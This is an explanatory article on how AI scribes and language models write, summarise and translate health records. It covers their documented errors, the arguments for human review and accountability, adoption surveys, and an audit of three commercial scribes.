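# Can AI be trusted to interpret and translate human records, and what can human reviewers add?

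## What is the claim, and what do AI systems do with records?

Health and social care services keep records on the people they look after, such as medical charts, case files, letters and test results. Until a few years ago people wrote nearly all of this text, but services now use large language models (LLMs), AI systems that produce text from text, to write some of it. The best-known products are AI scribes, which NHS England's *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings* describes as tools that capture a conversation in the background and turn it into a summary or a letter. Other products condense existing files, or put them into another language or simpler words. Critics hold that nobody should trust this work unless a person checks it before it enters the record.

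In one case from England, an AI-written text told a patient that they had demyelination, the nerve damage that underlies multiple sclerosis and some other conditions. The test result had read "null demyelination", meaning that there was none. The Next Web's *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records*, which picked up the story from the Guardian in August 2026, attributed the error to an AI scribe that had dropped a single word. Digital Trends adds that the tool was working from a summary of an MRI scan. The press accounts do not establish whether the tool heard the summary or read it, which matters because mishearing could explain the error only if the summary was spoken.

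The case came from Healthwatch England, the statutory body that represents patients. Its *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (2026) appears to tell the same patient's story. The patient worked in healthcare, noticed the misdiagnosis and reported it. Someone without that background might well have believed the diagnosis. Staff eventually corrected the text and called the mistake a typo.

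### Three claims that people run together

Objections to using AI with records usually combine three claims. The error claim is that AI makes too many mistakes. The meaning claim is that AI does not understand what a record means, so it can get every word of a note right and still miss the point. The accountability claim is that AI cannot answer for what it writes. Different evidence bears on each claim. Researchers can test the error claim by counting mistakes, and better models can weaken it. Even a model that never got a word wrong would not weaken the accountability claim, because nobody can discipline software or strike it off a register.

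The claim about errors comes from patient groups and clinicians. Healthwatch England began its research after patients complained of mistakes in their records, and Rachel Power, chief executive of the Patients Association, has raised similar concerns. OECD's *AI Medical Scribe Software Raises Safety Concerns Amid Regulatory Rollback Proposals* (2026), an AI-generated digest of press reports, reports that clinicians at Kaiser Permanente in Oakland, California, say their scribe, made by Abridge, often produces inaccurate notes that they have to correct. In Australia, AusDoc's *Doctors using AI scribes say hallucinations are 'frequent'* gives examples of errors that doctors reported to Avant, a medical insurer, including a neurological examination that never took place.

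Collections like these prove that errors happen, but they cannot show how often, or whether a tired doctor typing notes in the evening makes fewer. Healthwatch England says it is unclear whether AI scribes put more or fewer inaccuracies into summaries than clinicians do, and one of its respondents found a clinic letter more accurate than earlier ones.

The meaning claim comes mostly from clinicians and from scholars who study them. One GP surveyed for *Ambient AI in primary care* (Blease, Kharko and colleagues, 2026) wrote that AI notes "don't capture the uncertainty and art of general practice". Another complained that the scribe made every consultation look the same. At the University of Edinburgh, Lucas Seuren and two colleagues reviewed 27 articles and found that scribes can miss facial expressions, gestures and emotional state, and that AI summaries tend to favour clinical facts over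 the patient's own story. Social workers say much the same about case files, as do translators about documents whose words mean more than their dictionary definitions. In *The Silent Consultation, Where's Wally? & Nobody's Story*, Hassey and Gooch (2026) argue that writing the note is part of how a doctor thinks, so something would be lost even if a machine wrote the note perfectly.

Some of this evidence reflects the limits of audio recording, which can't capture a wince however well the model handles language. As for the rest, *Beyond Time Saved*, a proposal for how to evaluate these tools, treats lost narrative and weaker clinical reasoning as plausible hypotheses that researchers should test, and says they have not yet been established as harms of AI scribes. It seems right to treat them that way for now.

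Official guidance largely agrees with the critics on accountability. NHS England says staff must check a scribe's text before adding it to a record and are responsible for its accuracy. *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation*, a review by Kuhn (2026), takes the same position for clinicians in general: whoever signs the note is responsible for it. Because the guidance names someone responsible, The Next Web overstates the problem for England when it describes a chain in which no link is obviously anyone's responsibility. The dispute is over whether the right people bear that responsibility. *AI scribes spread rapidly across UK primary care* reports that liability stays with individual users or their practices, and Healthwatch England also wants clear roles for manufacturers, the services that buy the tools and regulators.

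### What the systems do

AI systems do four jobs with records, and each has its own input and its own readers.

| Task | What goes in | What comes out | Who reads it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing up a conversation | Speech | A transcript, then a draft note, often a letter too | The clinician who signs, later colleagues, the patient |
| Summarising a record | Existing notes, letters and results, sometimes years of them | A short overview | The next nurse, doctor or social worker; sometimes the patient |
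| Translating a record | A finished document | The same content in another language | The patient or family; sometimes an official |
| Rewriting in plain words | A finished document | A simpler version | The patient |

Writing up a conversation takes the most steps, and Kuhn describes them in order. A microphone turns the sound of the room into an electrical signal, which the device measures thousands of times a second and stores as numbers. Speech-recognition software works out which words most probably produced the sounds. Often more than one reading fits, especially where people talk fast, talk over each other or use specialist terms. The software also separates the speakers and labels each as clinician, patient or relative. If a label is wrong, the transcript attributes the words to the wrong person, and a doctor's question can appear as a patient's statement.

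An LLM then receives the transcript and instructions about the format. It builds the note piece by piece, each time adding a likely continuation of the text so far, so the note tends to read smoothly whether or not it is right. The model has access only to the transcript, not to the consultation itself, so it cannot recover words lost at an earlier stage.

A transcript should contain everything, while a note should leave most of it out. O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues (2026) point out in *For the record* that deciding what to leave out takes judgement. In one comparison they cite, scribes had a first draft ready about a minute after a 15-minute consultation. The clinician then reviews and approves the draft, a step known as sign-off.

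AI scribe products differ in whether they keep the recording and transcript, which the clinician could use to check the note. O'Kane and colleagues prefer automatic deletion where appropriate. NHS North East London's *AI Scribe Patient Info Leaflet* (2025) assures patients that the scribe does not store their voice recordings. Deletion protects privacy, but once the recording and transcript are gone, the clinician can check the note only against memory.

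To summarise a record, an AI system works from existing text rather than audio. The software gives the model the record, or the parts that seem relevant, with an instruction such as "write the hospital course summary", the part of a discharge document that describes what happened during a stay. The source survives, so in principle anyone can check the summary against it, but that means reading the long file that the summary was supposed to save them from reading. Errors can be as serious as those in a consultation note. Fortune (2025) reported on a London patient whose GP record included diagnoses that an AI summary had invented.

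It is hard to find someone who can check a translation. A doctor who sends a discharge letter in Polish usually cannot read Polish, and the patient may not be able to read the English original. A plain-language version is easier to check because the doctor can read both texts, but the patient still has to take the simpler one on trust.

AI systems can also perform these tasks in sequence, turning one recording into a transcript, then a note, a letter and a translated letter, each based on the text before it. O'Kane and colleagues report that AI scribes already offer plain-language letters and translation of patient-facing text. Social workers and asylum officials use AI for the same tasks with home visits, case files and interviews.

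### Omission, fabrication and distortion

An invented consultation shows how the texts go wrong. The doctor asks, "Any chest pain since I last saw you?" The patient answers, "No chest pain, but I get breathless on the stairs, and that's new." The doctor says, "Stay on the bisoprolol, 2.5 milligrams, and come back if it gets worse." The patient says, "I will. My sister has asthma, so I did wonder."

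Suppose the AI scribe drafts this note: "Reports chest pain. History of asthma. Lungs clear on examination. Continue bisoprolol 2.5 mg."

Only the last statement is right. The note leaves out the new breathlessness, probably the most important thing the patient said, and the advice to come back. These are omissions, where the AI text leaves out something important in the source. "Lungs clear on examination" is a fabrication, a statement that the source does not support, which many writers call a hallucination. "Reports chest pain" is a distortion, because the source mentions chest pain but the note drops the "no". The asthma is also a distortion, because it is the sister who has it. The demyelination case is the same kind of error as the chest pain.

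Nothing in the note looks odd, so a reader who was not in the room could catch none of these mistakes. Omissions are hard to catch even for someone who was there, because there is nothing on the page to question.

The boundaries of these classes are blurry. If the doctor listened to the patient's lungs without saying so, the sentence in the note is true but the transcript doesn't support it. Whether it counts as an error depends on the study's review standard, the rule its reviewers use to decide. People can also disagree about which omissions matter. Few would miss the sister's asthma if the note left it out, but a chest specialist might. Researchers also classify errors differently. O'Kane and colleagues use only two categories, hallucinations and omissions, so a lost "no" has no obvious category. Two studies of identical notes can therefore report different numbers of fabrications just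 because they classify errors differently.

### The people in between

"A human in the loop" can refer to several different people, most commonly the clinician who signs the note. Before AI, that clinician normally wrote, typed or dictated the note, but with an AI scribe they edit a draft instead. A leaflet from NHS North East London tells patients that their clinician will review and edit all the notes before saving them. That promise depends on busy clinicians doing so, rather than on the software.

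Some doctors already had human help with their notes. A human scribe sits in on the consultation, or dials in, and writes the note while the doctor talks to the patient. O'Kane and colleagues describe a hybrid service in which human scribes review AI drafts. A transcriptionist, in Britain often a medical secretary, types up what the doctor has dictated. Professional transcription gets roughly 6% of words wrong by the usual measure. But a doctor who dictates has already decided what the note should contain, and the typist only has to get the words down, whereas an AI scribe also selects the content.

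Translators work on written documents and interpreters on live speech. Before AI, they did all the translating themselves. Many translators now do post-editing, correcting a machine's draft. An interpreter in the room can still stop and ask what a patient meant. Social workers write up their own visits and meetings, and have often known the family for years.

These people have different things to check against, so each could catch errors that the others would miss. The signing clinician and the social worker remember the meeting. A transcriptionist has the recording but may never have met the patient. The translator has both texts but doesn't know what happened in the clinic.

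### How widely services use AI scribes

AI scribe use has grown fast among British GPs. Blease and colleagues surveyed 1,003 of them in August 2025 and found that 14% were using one. A Queen Mary University of London survey of 598 GPs, published in June 2026, found that 40% were using one and another 23% had done so in the past. Current users ran the scribe in 60% of their consultations on average, according to Barts Charity's *4 in 10 GPs use AI scribes despite concerns* (2026). The samples differ, so the two surveys show only roughly how fast use has grown. Official encouragement has played a part. In January 2026 NHS England urged providers to adopt the tools and published a registry of 19 suppliers that had certified themselves, according to Healthwatch North Yorkshire's *AI in NHS care* (2026). By August, services in England were using 27 different scribes.

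In the United States, the figure depends on whether one counts hospitals or doctors. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026) found in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* that 73% of hospitals used AI to document consultations in 2025. A hospital counts towards the 73% whether a few of its doctors use the tool or all of them do. Fewer hospitals used AI to write discharge summaries for patients (34%) or to summarise charts for nursing handovers (33%).

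Surveys of doctors show lower use. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), carried out in January and February, 28% used AI for billing codes, charts or visit notes, up from 21% in 2024. Use for chart summaries had risen from 12% to 28%, and for translation from 14% to 18%. Among members of the doctors' network Doximity, a similar 29% used AI scribes in the winter of 2025–26, up from 20% the previous spring.

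Data from elsewhere are less complete. *Real-world evaluation of an ambient AI scribe in Spanish outpatient care* covers one provider, where scribe use rose from 2.7% of outpatient consultations in September 2024 to about 31% in December 2025. Heidi, the company whose scribe dominated among the British GPs in the 2025 survey, reports its own worldwide count of about 2.7 million patient interactions a week in *Clinicians Are Adopting AI to Solve the Documentation Crisis* (2026).

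Patients seem to know little about this. If two in five GPs use a scribe for three in five of their consultations, about a quarter of British GP consultations now involve one. Yet in a YouGov poll from April 2026, printed in Healthwatch England's *Full Public Committee Papers* (2026), only 11% of adults in England who had a GP or hospital appointment in the past year said a scribe had been used. The poll covered months when fewer doctors had the tools, which explains some of the gap. Healthwatch England leaves open whether the rest is due to slow adoption or to doctors not mentioning the scribe. Of the 307 people who knew, 18% had found out only afterwards.

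## What are the arguments for keeping a person between the AI and the record?

Critics have five arguments for keeping a person between an AI system and the record. AI makes mistakes, and those mistakes stay in the record. It misses whatever people do not say aloud. Writing notes helps clinicians think, so clinicians who stop writing them may think less. Somebody has to answer for what goes into the record. And people have a claim to be described by someone who has met them.

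Better models could weaken the arguments about mistakes and unspoken signs, but the other three do not depend on the model's accuracy. A flawless AI scribe might even strengthen the argument about thinking, because it would give clinicians less reason to work on the draft.

### Mistakes that stay in the record

Staff who were not at a consultation may later act on a mistake in its record. AI systems make such mistakes, and someone who was present, or who has the source, could catch them, so that person should check the text before anyone relies on it.

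Trust the Evidence's *The AI Scribe Illusion* gives the example of a note that reads "no masses found" when nobody examined the patient. Such a phrase "acquires authority merely by existing as part of the permanent record", so the next doctor may see no reason to feel for a lump.

There is some experimental evidence that an error in one document can be repeated in the next. Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci (2026) tested this in *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop*, using the records of 300 hospital patients. One LLM added a possible diagnosis to a note, although it appeared nowhere else in the record. A second model, a mid-sized version of Gemma 4, then wrote the hospital course summary. The planted diagnosis appeared in the summary about 25% of the time when it was one that often accompanies the patient's main illness, and 16% of the time when it was one that rarely does. For five other models,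 the rates ranged from 3% to 31%.

A doctor on the team reviewed 24 cases and judged 14 of the planted diagnoses to be truly unsupported. Seven of those reached the summary, and five of the seven seemed likely to cause needless tests or a change in care. Standard measures of summary quality did not detect the problem. The errors were artificial and the models were not the strongest available, so these figures don't estimate rates in a real hospital, but they make it credible that errors persist. A doctor's unsupported guess would presumably persist just as easily.

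People also put many mistakes into records. In *Who Is the Author of a Clinical Note?* Nair, a physician who spent months reading other doctors' notes, reports that doctors or their software had carried forward most of the average note from earlier in the chart and added only a line or two about the current visit. One nurse quoted in *Clinician Perspectives on Ambient AI Scribes in the Intensive Care Unit* thought AI would help because doctors' notes sometimes "have too much copy and paste". In *AI Scribes*, Coiera and Fraile-Navarro (2026) add that burnout and overload already cause errors, which AI scribes may reduce. They suspect that people make mistakes when their attention lapses, while software doesn't tire but may confidently add a drug that nobody mentioned.

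To support their conclusion, critics need to show that unchecked AI notes contain more harmful errors than the notes people write now, and that reviewers remove those errors. Neither is safe to assume. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes a randomised trial in which doctors diagnosed written cases. Doctors with access to GPT-4, now an old model, scored 76%, doctors without it scored 74%, and the model alone scored 92%. Diagnosing a written case is a different task from checking a note, but the trial suggests that adding a person does not automatically improve accuracy.

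### What nobody says aloud

An AI scribe builds its note from words, but much of what a clinician learns in a consultation is never put into words. The record will lack that information unless someone who was in the room adds it.

Paul Boyer, a psychotherapist at Kaiser Permanente in Oakland, says in a HealthDay report (2026) that how manic patients speak matters more than what they say, and that his AI scribe struggles to pick this up. One sign of mania, a state of abnormally high mood and energy, is rapid speech that is hard to interrupt, but the same words can look unremarkable in writing.

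The University of Edinburgh review makes a similar case for consultations in general. Silence can signal hesitation or discomfort but does not appear in the transcript, according to Medical Economics' account of the review, *AI scribes fail to note patient experiences, U.K. review finds* (2026). Sounds such as "um" and "hmm" convey doubt and emotion, but speech software often drops or garbles them.

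AI scribes can also miss background that the doctor and patient share. For *Impact of Ambient Scribes on Primary Care Communication Pathways*, Huang, Jelich and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 family doctors in the Toronto area in late 2024, and 14 described scribes omitting things that had gone unspoken. One had talked to a patient about weight loss, nutrition and blood pressure, but the note didn't mention the underlying problem, which was metastatic cancer. Another had to ask patients to name the body part when they pointed and said "here".

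Tone and pace are easier to recover than gestures because they are in the recording and are lost only when software turns it into text. A model that worked directly on the audio might pick up some of what Boyer hears. A camera would also capture gestures, but the Edinburgh team found that patients may already hold back about drugs, domestic abuse or mental health when they know that AI is processing the conversation.

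For now, clinicians can add what the scribe missed. One of the Toronto doctors waits until the patient has left, then asks the scribe to add that the patient has "very significant health anxiety". Another told a patient about a lump that needed investigation, and only afterwards wrote down how worrying it looked.

These additions do not always supply everything that is missing. *Ambient scribe in general practice* compared AI scribes' notes with notes that GPs had written. The scribes often failed to summarise the physical examination properly because the GPs had not described it aloud in enough detail. GPs added findings by hand, but the finished notes still covered fewer symptom details than the notes GPs had written themselves.

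On the other hand, a doctor who is not typing can watch the patient. Only two of the 17 Toronto doctors said they now noticed more body language and facial expressions. A fair test would therefore compare what doctors notice and act on, as well as what ends up in the note.

### Does AI understand what it writes?

Critics who say AI misses context often also argue that it does not understand records at all. In *AI Scribes, Efficiency, and Professional Meaning*, Stein writes that "a plausible narrative is not understanding". KevinMD's *the limits of large language models in clinical practice* (2026) argues that LLMs do not detect when an illness departs from the expected pattern and do not adjust when new facts appear. Trust the Evidence describes an AI scribe as a predictor of likely text that cannot reliably distinguish a passing thought from a definite diagnosis.

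Some reported mistakes do look like failures of understanding. Rebecca Andrews, a physician at UConn Health, describes one in TechTarget's *AI scribe note quality under question as adoption grows*. Her patient said she could try to eat more meat for protein, and the AI scribe inferred that the patient was vegetarian. In a subtler example from Liu and colleagues, a doctor mentions a cancer's return, calling it "unlikely", only because the patient has asked about it many times. An AI system may take the remark as a sign that the doctor is actively considering a recurrence.

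The opposing case rests on model performance. GPT-4 outscored doctors on the diagnostic cases that Sánchez describes, and Liu and colleagues cite work in which LLMs reached expert-level accuracy on exam-style medical questions and reasoning tasks. If a system draws the right conclusions from a case it has never seen, it is hard to say what more "understanding" would add. Sceptics can reply that exam cases present the facts already organized, and Liu and colleagues also cite studies in which models did much worse when they had to get the facts through conversation.

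The two sides may mean different things by "understanding". If understanding ought to show in the text, researchers can test for it by giving models and junior doctors the same transcripts, full of hedges, jokes and remarks about relatives, and counting the misreadings. One result from the planted-diagnosis experiment counts against Trust the Evidence. When the models passed on a possible diagnosis, they nearly always kept it as a possibility, and turned it into a confirmed one in at most 0.6% of cases. In written records, at least, these models could tell a tentative thought from a diagnosis. Their weakness was repeating possibilities that were not worth repeating. A locum who had never met the patient could also misread the statement that the cancer was "unlikely" to return, since the explanation is not in the record.

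If understanding means having beliefs and intentions, a reader can't tell from a note whether its writer understands. Ursin and Salloch (2026) argue in *The Ethics of AI Scribes as Epistemic Agents* that current systems lack intentionality but still shape what counts as knowledge in the record. Their lack of intentionality matters more for responsibility than for accuracy.

### Writing as thinking

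To write a note, a clinician has to decide what matters, settle on an explanation and notice what is missing. If software writes the note, some of that thinking may never happen, and clinicians who do less of it may reason less well, whether about today's patient or over a career. This argument requires more of clinicians than the others do. Checking a finished draft would not be enough, because the benefit is supposed to come from composing the note.

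Some doctors say that typing their own notes helped them notice what they had missed. One in Toronto used to glance at a half-typed note, wonder why it looked so short, and realise that some questions had gone unasked. Robert Wachter, who chairs the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), told an interviewer that typing used to jog his memory in the same way. Stein points out that when a doctor delegates to a trainee, someone in the room still does the thinking, whereas with an AI scribe, he says, part of it is lost.

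The Edinburgh researchers call this cognitive offloading, the handing of mental effort to a tool, and warn that it can weaken memory and skill. Their review offers limited support for this. Only 13 of the 27 articles were empirical studies, and the researchers say their analysis of risks rests largely on editorials and opinion pieces. The reports they found of clinicians who did not recognise their own notes, or could not remember the patient at the next visit, are anecdotal. Five of the 17 Toronto doctors did describe weaker recall, but that is only suggestive.

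Evidence from other tools is mixed. In a before-and-after study of colonoscopy that Sánchez reports, the rate at which doctors found precancerous growths without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after they had used AI routinely. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), people who habitually use GPS have worse spatial memory, but reviews of 79 and 54 classroom studies found that calculators improved students' skills. None of this evidence is about writing notes. Trainees are probably most at risk. *Re-Centering Clinical Documentation in the Age of AI Scribes* describes educators' fear of "never-skilling", in which people who start with AI too early never acquire the skill.

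Clinicians who type less may think better, though, since typing is not the same as reasoning. Twelve of the Toronto doctors said that scribes lightened their mental load. An evaluation behind NHS England's policy covered more than 17,000 patient encounters and reported that clinicians spent 23.5% more time interacting directly with patients. Hassey and Gooch accept that figure but question whether it measures what matters. It does not measure reasoning. Wachter misses the prompts but doubts that he will lose the ability to judge whether a note is accurate.

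The closest thing to a direct test is a Yale study, *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe* (Talwalkar, Wright and colleagues, 2026). In May 2025, first-year medical students examined a simulated patient and wrote their own notes. Then 47 of them received a note that Abridge's AI scribe had made from the same encounter, and used it to revise their own. Older students scored the original and revised notes without knowing which was which. Scores for the assessment, which sets out what seems to be wrong with the patient, hardly changed. Average scores for the plan of care fell from 82 to 77 out of 100, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

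Seeing the AI note did not clearly harm the students' reasoning, but they had done that reasoning before they saw it. The worry is about people who start from an AI draft, and the study included none. A better test would randomly assign trainees to write first or to edit an AI draft for months, then compare how well they reason without AI.

### Someone to answer for an entry

Patients, colleagues and courts sometimes want to know why an entry reads as it does. Answering them requires a person who knows the reason and can face consequences if it is bad.

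AI scribes make it harder to say who is responsible for a record. Ursin and Salloch worry that nobody can tell who is accountable for a phrase or an omitted detail. In Sánchez's comparison, an identifiable, licensed clinician is responsible for unaided clinical judgement, but with AI decision support, responsibility is spread across developers, the organisations that deploy the system and the people who use it.

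When a doctor signs a note without checking it, the accountability is only formal. Medical Economics reports that UCSF has no technical way to confirm that a doctor has read a note before signing it. Wachter says that no human who had seen 49 perfect notes would be fully attentive for the fiftieth. Researchers call this automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output and overlook signs that it is wrong. A doctor who skimmed the note can take the blame for it but may be unable to explain it. The problem is older than AI. Nair's doubts about whether the signer of a note is still its author came from reading notes full of text carried forward from earlier ones.

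If a person is to answer for the record, that person has to check it, which takes time. In *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (2026), three physicians reviewed AI drafts for 24 cases. They rated the drafts about as good as their own work and changed roughly 8% of the content, yet did not report significant time savings. The paper calls this an "accountability paradox" because the doctor still has to verify the whole draft, however accurate it is. More accurate models might even make checking harder, because people easily stop looking for rare errors.

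Perhaps a hospital or a software company could answer for a mistake instead of an individual, since it can investigate the mistake, correct it and pay compensation. Andrews wants clinicians and vendors to share accountability. That seems fairer to clinicians, but it would not ensure that anyone could explain why a note calls a patient's pain "mild". To test whether sign-off ensures this, a hospital could ask signers to explain randomly chosen entries some weeks after signing them.

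### The person in the record

A record affects how strangers treat the person it describes, so that person has a claim to be described by someone who has met them and whom they can challenge if the description is wrong. An AI system has only processed their words. On this view, a clinician or social worker should write the description, or at least adopt it as their own.

One patient in Toronto wanted the AI scribe turned off while discussing a sensitive subject, even after his doctor promised to delete the recording. The doctor's impression was that he did not want "somebody else to formulate an opinion or note on him". In *Clinician as editor*, Altschuler, Huntington and colleagues (2024) give a reason to take such feelings seriously. They argue that, now that many patients can read their notes, the note has become part of the conversation between doctor and patient, and a careless one can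 damage the relationship.

Most patients do not object to AI scribes. Medical Economics reports that fewer than 10% declined one in a trial at the University of California, Los Angeles, and that about two-thirds of surveyed Kaiser Permanente patients were comfortable with the technology. But accepting a scribe when your own doctor will sign the note does not mean accepting a description that nobody has read.

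Some patients can check the record themselves. KFF Health News' *Doctors Increasingly See AI Scribes in a Positive Light. But Hiccups Persist* describes Jeannine Urban, a patient in Pennsylvania whose doctor showed her the AI summary at the end of a check-up. She found it very thorough, and could read the note again at home. Patients are well placed to check what they said but less able to check a diagnosis. The patient who caught the false report of demyelination worked in healthcare. Other patients are too ill or too young to read their notes, or do not know the language.

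People who have met the patient have not always described patients fairly. Ursin and Salloch point out that clinicians have often failed to take reports of pain from women and minority patients seriously. Philosophers call this testimonial injustice, the unfair dismissal of what someone says because of who they are. A faithful record of the patient's own words would be harder to play down, but speech recognition often works less well for people with strong accents or speech impairments, which could bring the unfairness back.

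These arguments support a right to challenge the record, and a named person to take the challenge to, more clearly than they support having a person write every line. Ursin and Salloch propose a "contestability window", a limited period in which the recording or transcript remains available for checking, with the patient's consent, before the system deletes it. A patient who disputed a note could then check it against the recording or transcript instead of relying on memory. The drawback is that intimate conversations would be stored for longer, and hackers might get hold of them or lawyers might demand them.

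## What do AI scribes get wrong when they write up a consultation?

An AI scribe can make mistakes at any step between the conversation and the finished note, and later steps often don't correct earlier mistakes. In simulated consultations for *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes*, one scribe carried 11 of an interpreter's 20 mistakes into the note, and another carried 12.

### Misheard words and mixed-up speakers

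In *Accuracy of large language model transcription of simulated physician-patient verbal interactions*, Nolan and Burke (2026) recorded 12 consultations between medical students and actors playing patients. They transcribed them in May and June 2025 with Google's NotebookLM, a general-purpose tool rather than an AI scribe. It missed or mistranscribed 73 words in an average consultation of about 2,200, or 3.3%. Most errors were harmless, but 19 errors per consultation changed the meaning of a word or phrase. Medical terms such as "troponin" and "atorvastatin" caused 8 of the 19, and telling the model to expect such terms made no difference. A better microphone reduced the errors but did not eliminate them. The software also got 7.2% of the patients' words wrong, compared with 1.9% of the students', which matters because a note relies heavily on what the patient says.

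The usual measure of speech recognition, word error rate (WER), weights every wrong word equally, so a missing "not" counts no more than a missing "um". In an example from *WER is Unaware* (2025), an eye that was "not painful, just a bit gritty" became painful. In *Beyond WER* (2026), Jiang, Guo and colleagues tested how much such errors matter by adding background noise to 272 simulated consultations, transcribing them with OpenAI's speech recogniser Whisper, and having an LLM write the notes. Mild office, café and traffic noise raised the share of wrong words by only 0.71 percentage points, but it nearly doubled the share of notes that an AI judge rated unsafe, from 13.6%. In one transcript, pain that had been intense for "the last two hours" was recorded as lasting two days. In another, a patient who did not see a circular rash was recorded as seeing one. A third, about a sore ankle, included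 the sentence "I take Metformin", though the patient had never mentioned this diabetes drug.

The system tested was a research set-up, not a commercial product, and it got about one word in six wrong even without the added noise. So the results are better evidence that small errors can cause harm than of how often they do.

Software can also transcribe every word correctly but attribute some to the wrong person. NotebookLM made about 15 mistakes per consultation about where one speaker stopped and the other began, and five of them changed the meaning. The same thing happens in real clinics. For *Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*, Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) interviewed 30 clinicians at the University of California, Irvine, who used Abridge's scribe. Some had seen a draft record a spouse's transplant as the patient's own. In another case, a nurse came in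 to discuss a different patient's chemotherapy order, and the draft included that discussion.

### Words that nobody spoke

Speech recognisers sometimes produce words when nobody is speaking. The best-known evidence is now old, dating from spring 2023, when Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) ran 13,140 short clips through Whisper for *Careless Whisper*. They found invented phrases or sentences in about 1% of the transcripts. Of those inventions, 38% were harmful, for example because they described violence or a made-up illness. One speaker recalled saying that there was nothing wrong, and Whisper added "you got quite a handicap".

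Whisper invented text more often for clips from people with aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. People with aphasia tend to pause more, and Whisper was more likely to invent text for clips with long pauses. By December 2023, after OpenAI had updated Whisper, only 12 of the 187 clips that had led to invented text still did. The team ran the same clips through systems from five other companies and found no invented text. But it had picked those clips because Whisper failed on them, so the other systems might have failed on different ones.

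Three newer speech recognisers have shown the same fault. In *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026), Qwen3-ASR, Seed-ASR and FunASR each produced text for at least a quarter of recordings that contained only noise. Whisper's large-v3 version still produced text for 40% of recordings without speech in a test cited by *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026). On another set of recordings the figure was 87%, which Aparin, Popov and colleagues cut to 27% by adjusting the model's internal signals (*Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, 2026). These rates do not apply to consultations, where people talk most of the time. The risk is probably greatest during silences, such as when a doctor listens to a patient's chest.

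Ordinary mishearing is also more common with some patients than with others. *Addressing Auditing Pitfalls in Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies* (Mei, Choi and colleagues, 2026), a later aphasia study by Koenecke's team, tested six widely used recognisers. They made 6 to 10 more errors per 100 words with people who had aphasia than with people who did not, though the transcripts date from October 2023. Kuhn cites similar work on home-health visits, where software transcribed Black patients less accurately than White patients.

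### Leaving out, guessing and filling in

Even with a perfect transcript, the LLM has to select what goes in the note. Several of the clinicians in Irvine said the scribe dropped symptoms the patient had denied, which help to rule out a diagnosis, and that they put these back. Rheumatologists found that a scribe could reduce a discussion of a drug's side effects to a vague mention of "risks". One subspecialist complained that the drafts "sounded like an internal medicine doctor".

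AI scribes may also overstate how certain the speakers were. One clinician told Guo and colleagues that a "possibly" spoken in the consultation became definite in the draft. Another said the scribe recorded a diagnosis as confirmed unless the doctor explained that the tests were meant to confirm it. The models in Liu and colleagues' planted-diagnosis experiment rarely did this, but they were summarising written records, in which someone had already written down the doubt. Clinicians may also remember the errors better than the accurate drafts.

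Some guessing by AI scribes is useful, but people disagree about how much is acceptable. In *Beyond Literal Summarization*, Vachhani, Shrisvastava and colleagues (2026), who work for a company that makes clinical documentation software, defend what they call reasonable clinical inference. If a patient describes burning pain in the upper abdomen and takes antacids, they would accept "likely" peptic ulcer disease in the note even if the doctor never named it, but not a drug, dose or test that nobody mentioned. A stricter reader could object that the doctor should make the diagnosis. A doctor who suspected something else would have to notice the added diagnosis and delete it.

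Templates can also lead to errors. A note usually has set fields for allergies, examination findings and a diagnosis. If the conversation didn't cover one of these, the scribe should leave the field blank or write "not discussed", but it may fill in something plausible instead.

### A census of three products

*One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed count of errors in current products. In June and August 2026 the researchers put 142 consultations through three commercial scribes, labelled A, B and C, and collected 565 notes. Scribes B and C listened to recordings. Scribe A received a written transcript and produced two notes per consultation, in different formats.

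None of the consultations involved real patients. In 57 of them, British clinicians talked to actors, and another 45 were simulated American clinic visits. The researchers wrote the remaining 40 and deliberately included details that scribes tend to mishandle in 30 of those.

An LLM, Claude Opus 5, checked each note against its transcript twelve times. In each of the first eleven checks, it looked for one kind of error, such as a wrong dose, and in the twelfth it looked for anything else. It found 13,678 candidate errors and rated 5,898 of them important enough to take further.

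The researchers then tried to eliminate as many candidates as they could. Two AI reviewers, Claude Opus 5 again and GPT-5.5 from a different company, each read the full note and transcript. The researchers told them to reject a candidate if they could defend doing so or were in doubt. A candidate that both reviewers kept counted as a verified error. When they disagreed, a third model, GPT-5.4, decided. Both reviewers kept 423 candidates and GPT-5.4 kept another 195, for a total of 618 verified errors, or about one in ten candidates.

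Those 618 findings came from 177 notes, so 31.3% of the notes had at least one verified error, with an uncertainty range of 27.0% to 35.6%. Because several passes could report the same mistake, the researchers estimate that the findings represent about 265 separate errors.

Since AI did nearly all of this work, two clinicians checked samples of it without knowing which suspected errors the AI reviewers had confirmed. A doctor on the research team upheld 20 of 21 confirmed errors, and a clinician with no other part in the study upheld 12 of 12. The samples also contained 13 suspected errors that the AI reviewers had rejected, and the clinicians judged all of those to be real too. The AI reviewers may have been too strict, in which case the true error rate is higher, or clinicians may tend to agree when shown a suspected error, since these two accepted 45 of the 46 they saw. The error rate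 does depend on how strict the reviewers are. Under a more lenient instruction, they found something wrong with nearly every note in a sample.

The 31.3% also depends on the mix of consultations. Errors appeared in 43% of notes from the British consultations with actors, compared with 17% of notes from the scenarios the researchers wrote, so the planted traps did not inflate the overall figure. Real consultations are longer and messier, and the rate in a working clinic could be quite different.

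The census is also unsuitable for choosing a product. The share of notes with an error ranged from 21% for Scribe A to 42% for Scribe C, but Scribe A did not have to process any audio. A companion paper, *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), warns against choosing or rejecting a scribe based on these results. The researchers have an interest in the subject because they sell tools for evaluating AI, but they tested none of their own products and have published their method.

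### The main groups of errors

About a third of the findings were distortions, 29% were fabrications and 23% were omissions. The share of omissions is smaller than in other audits, at least partly because the AI reviewers here rejected suspected omissions much more often than suspected fabrications.

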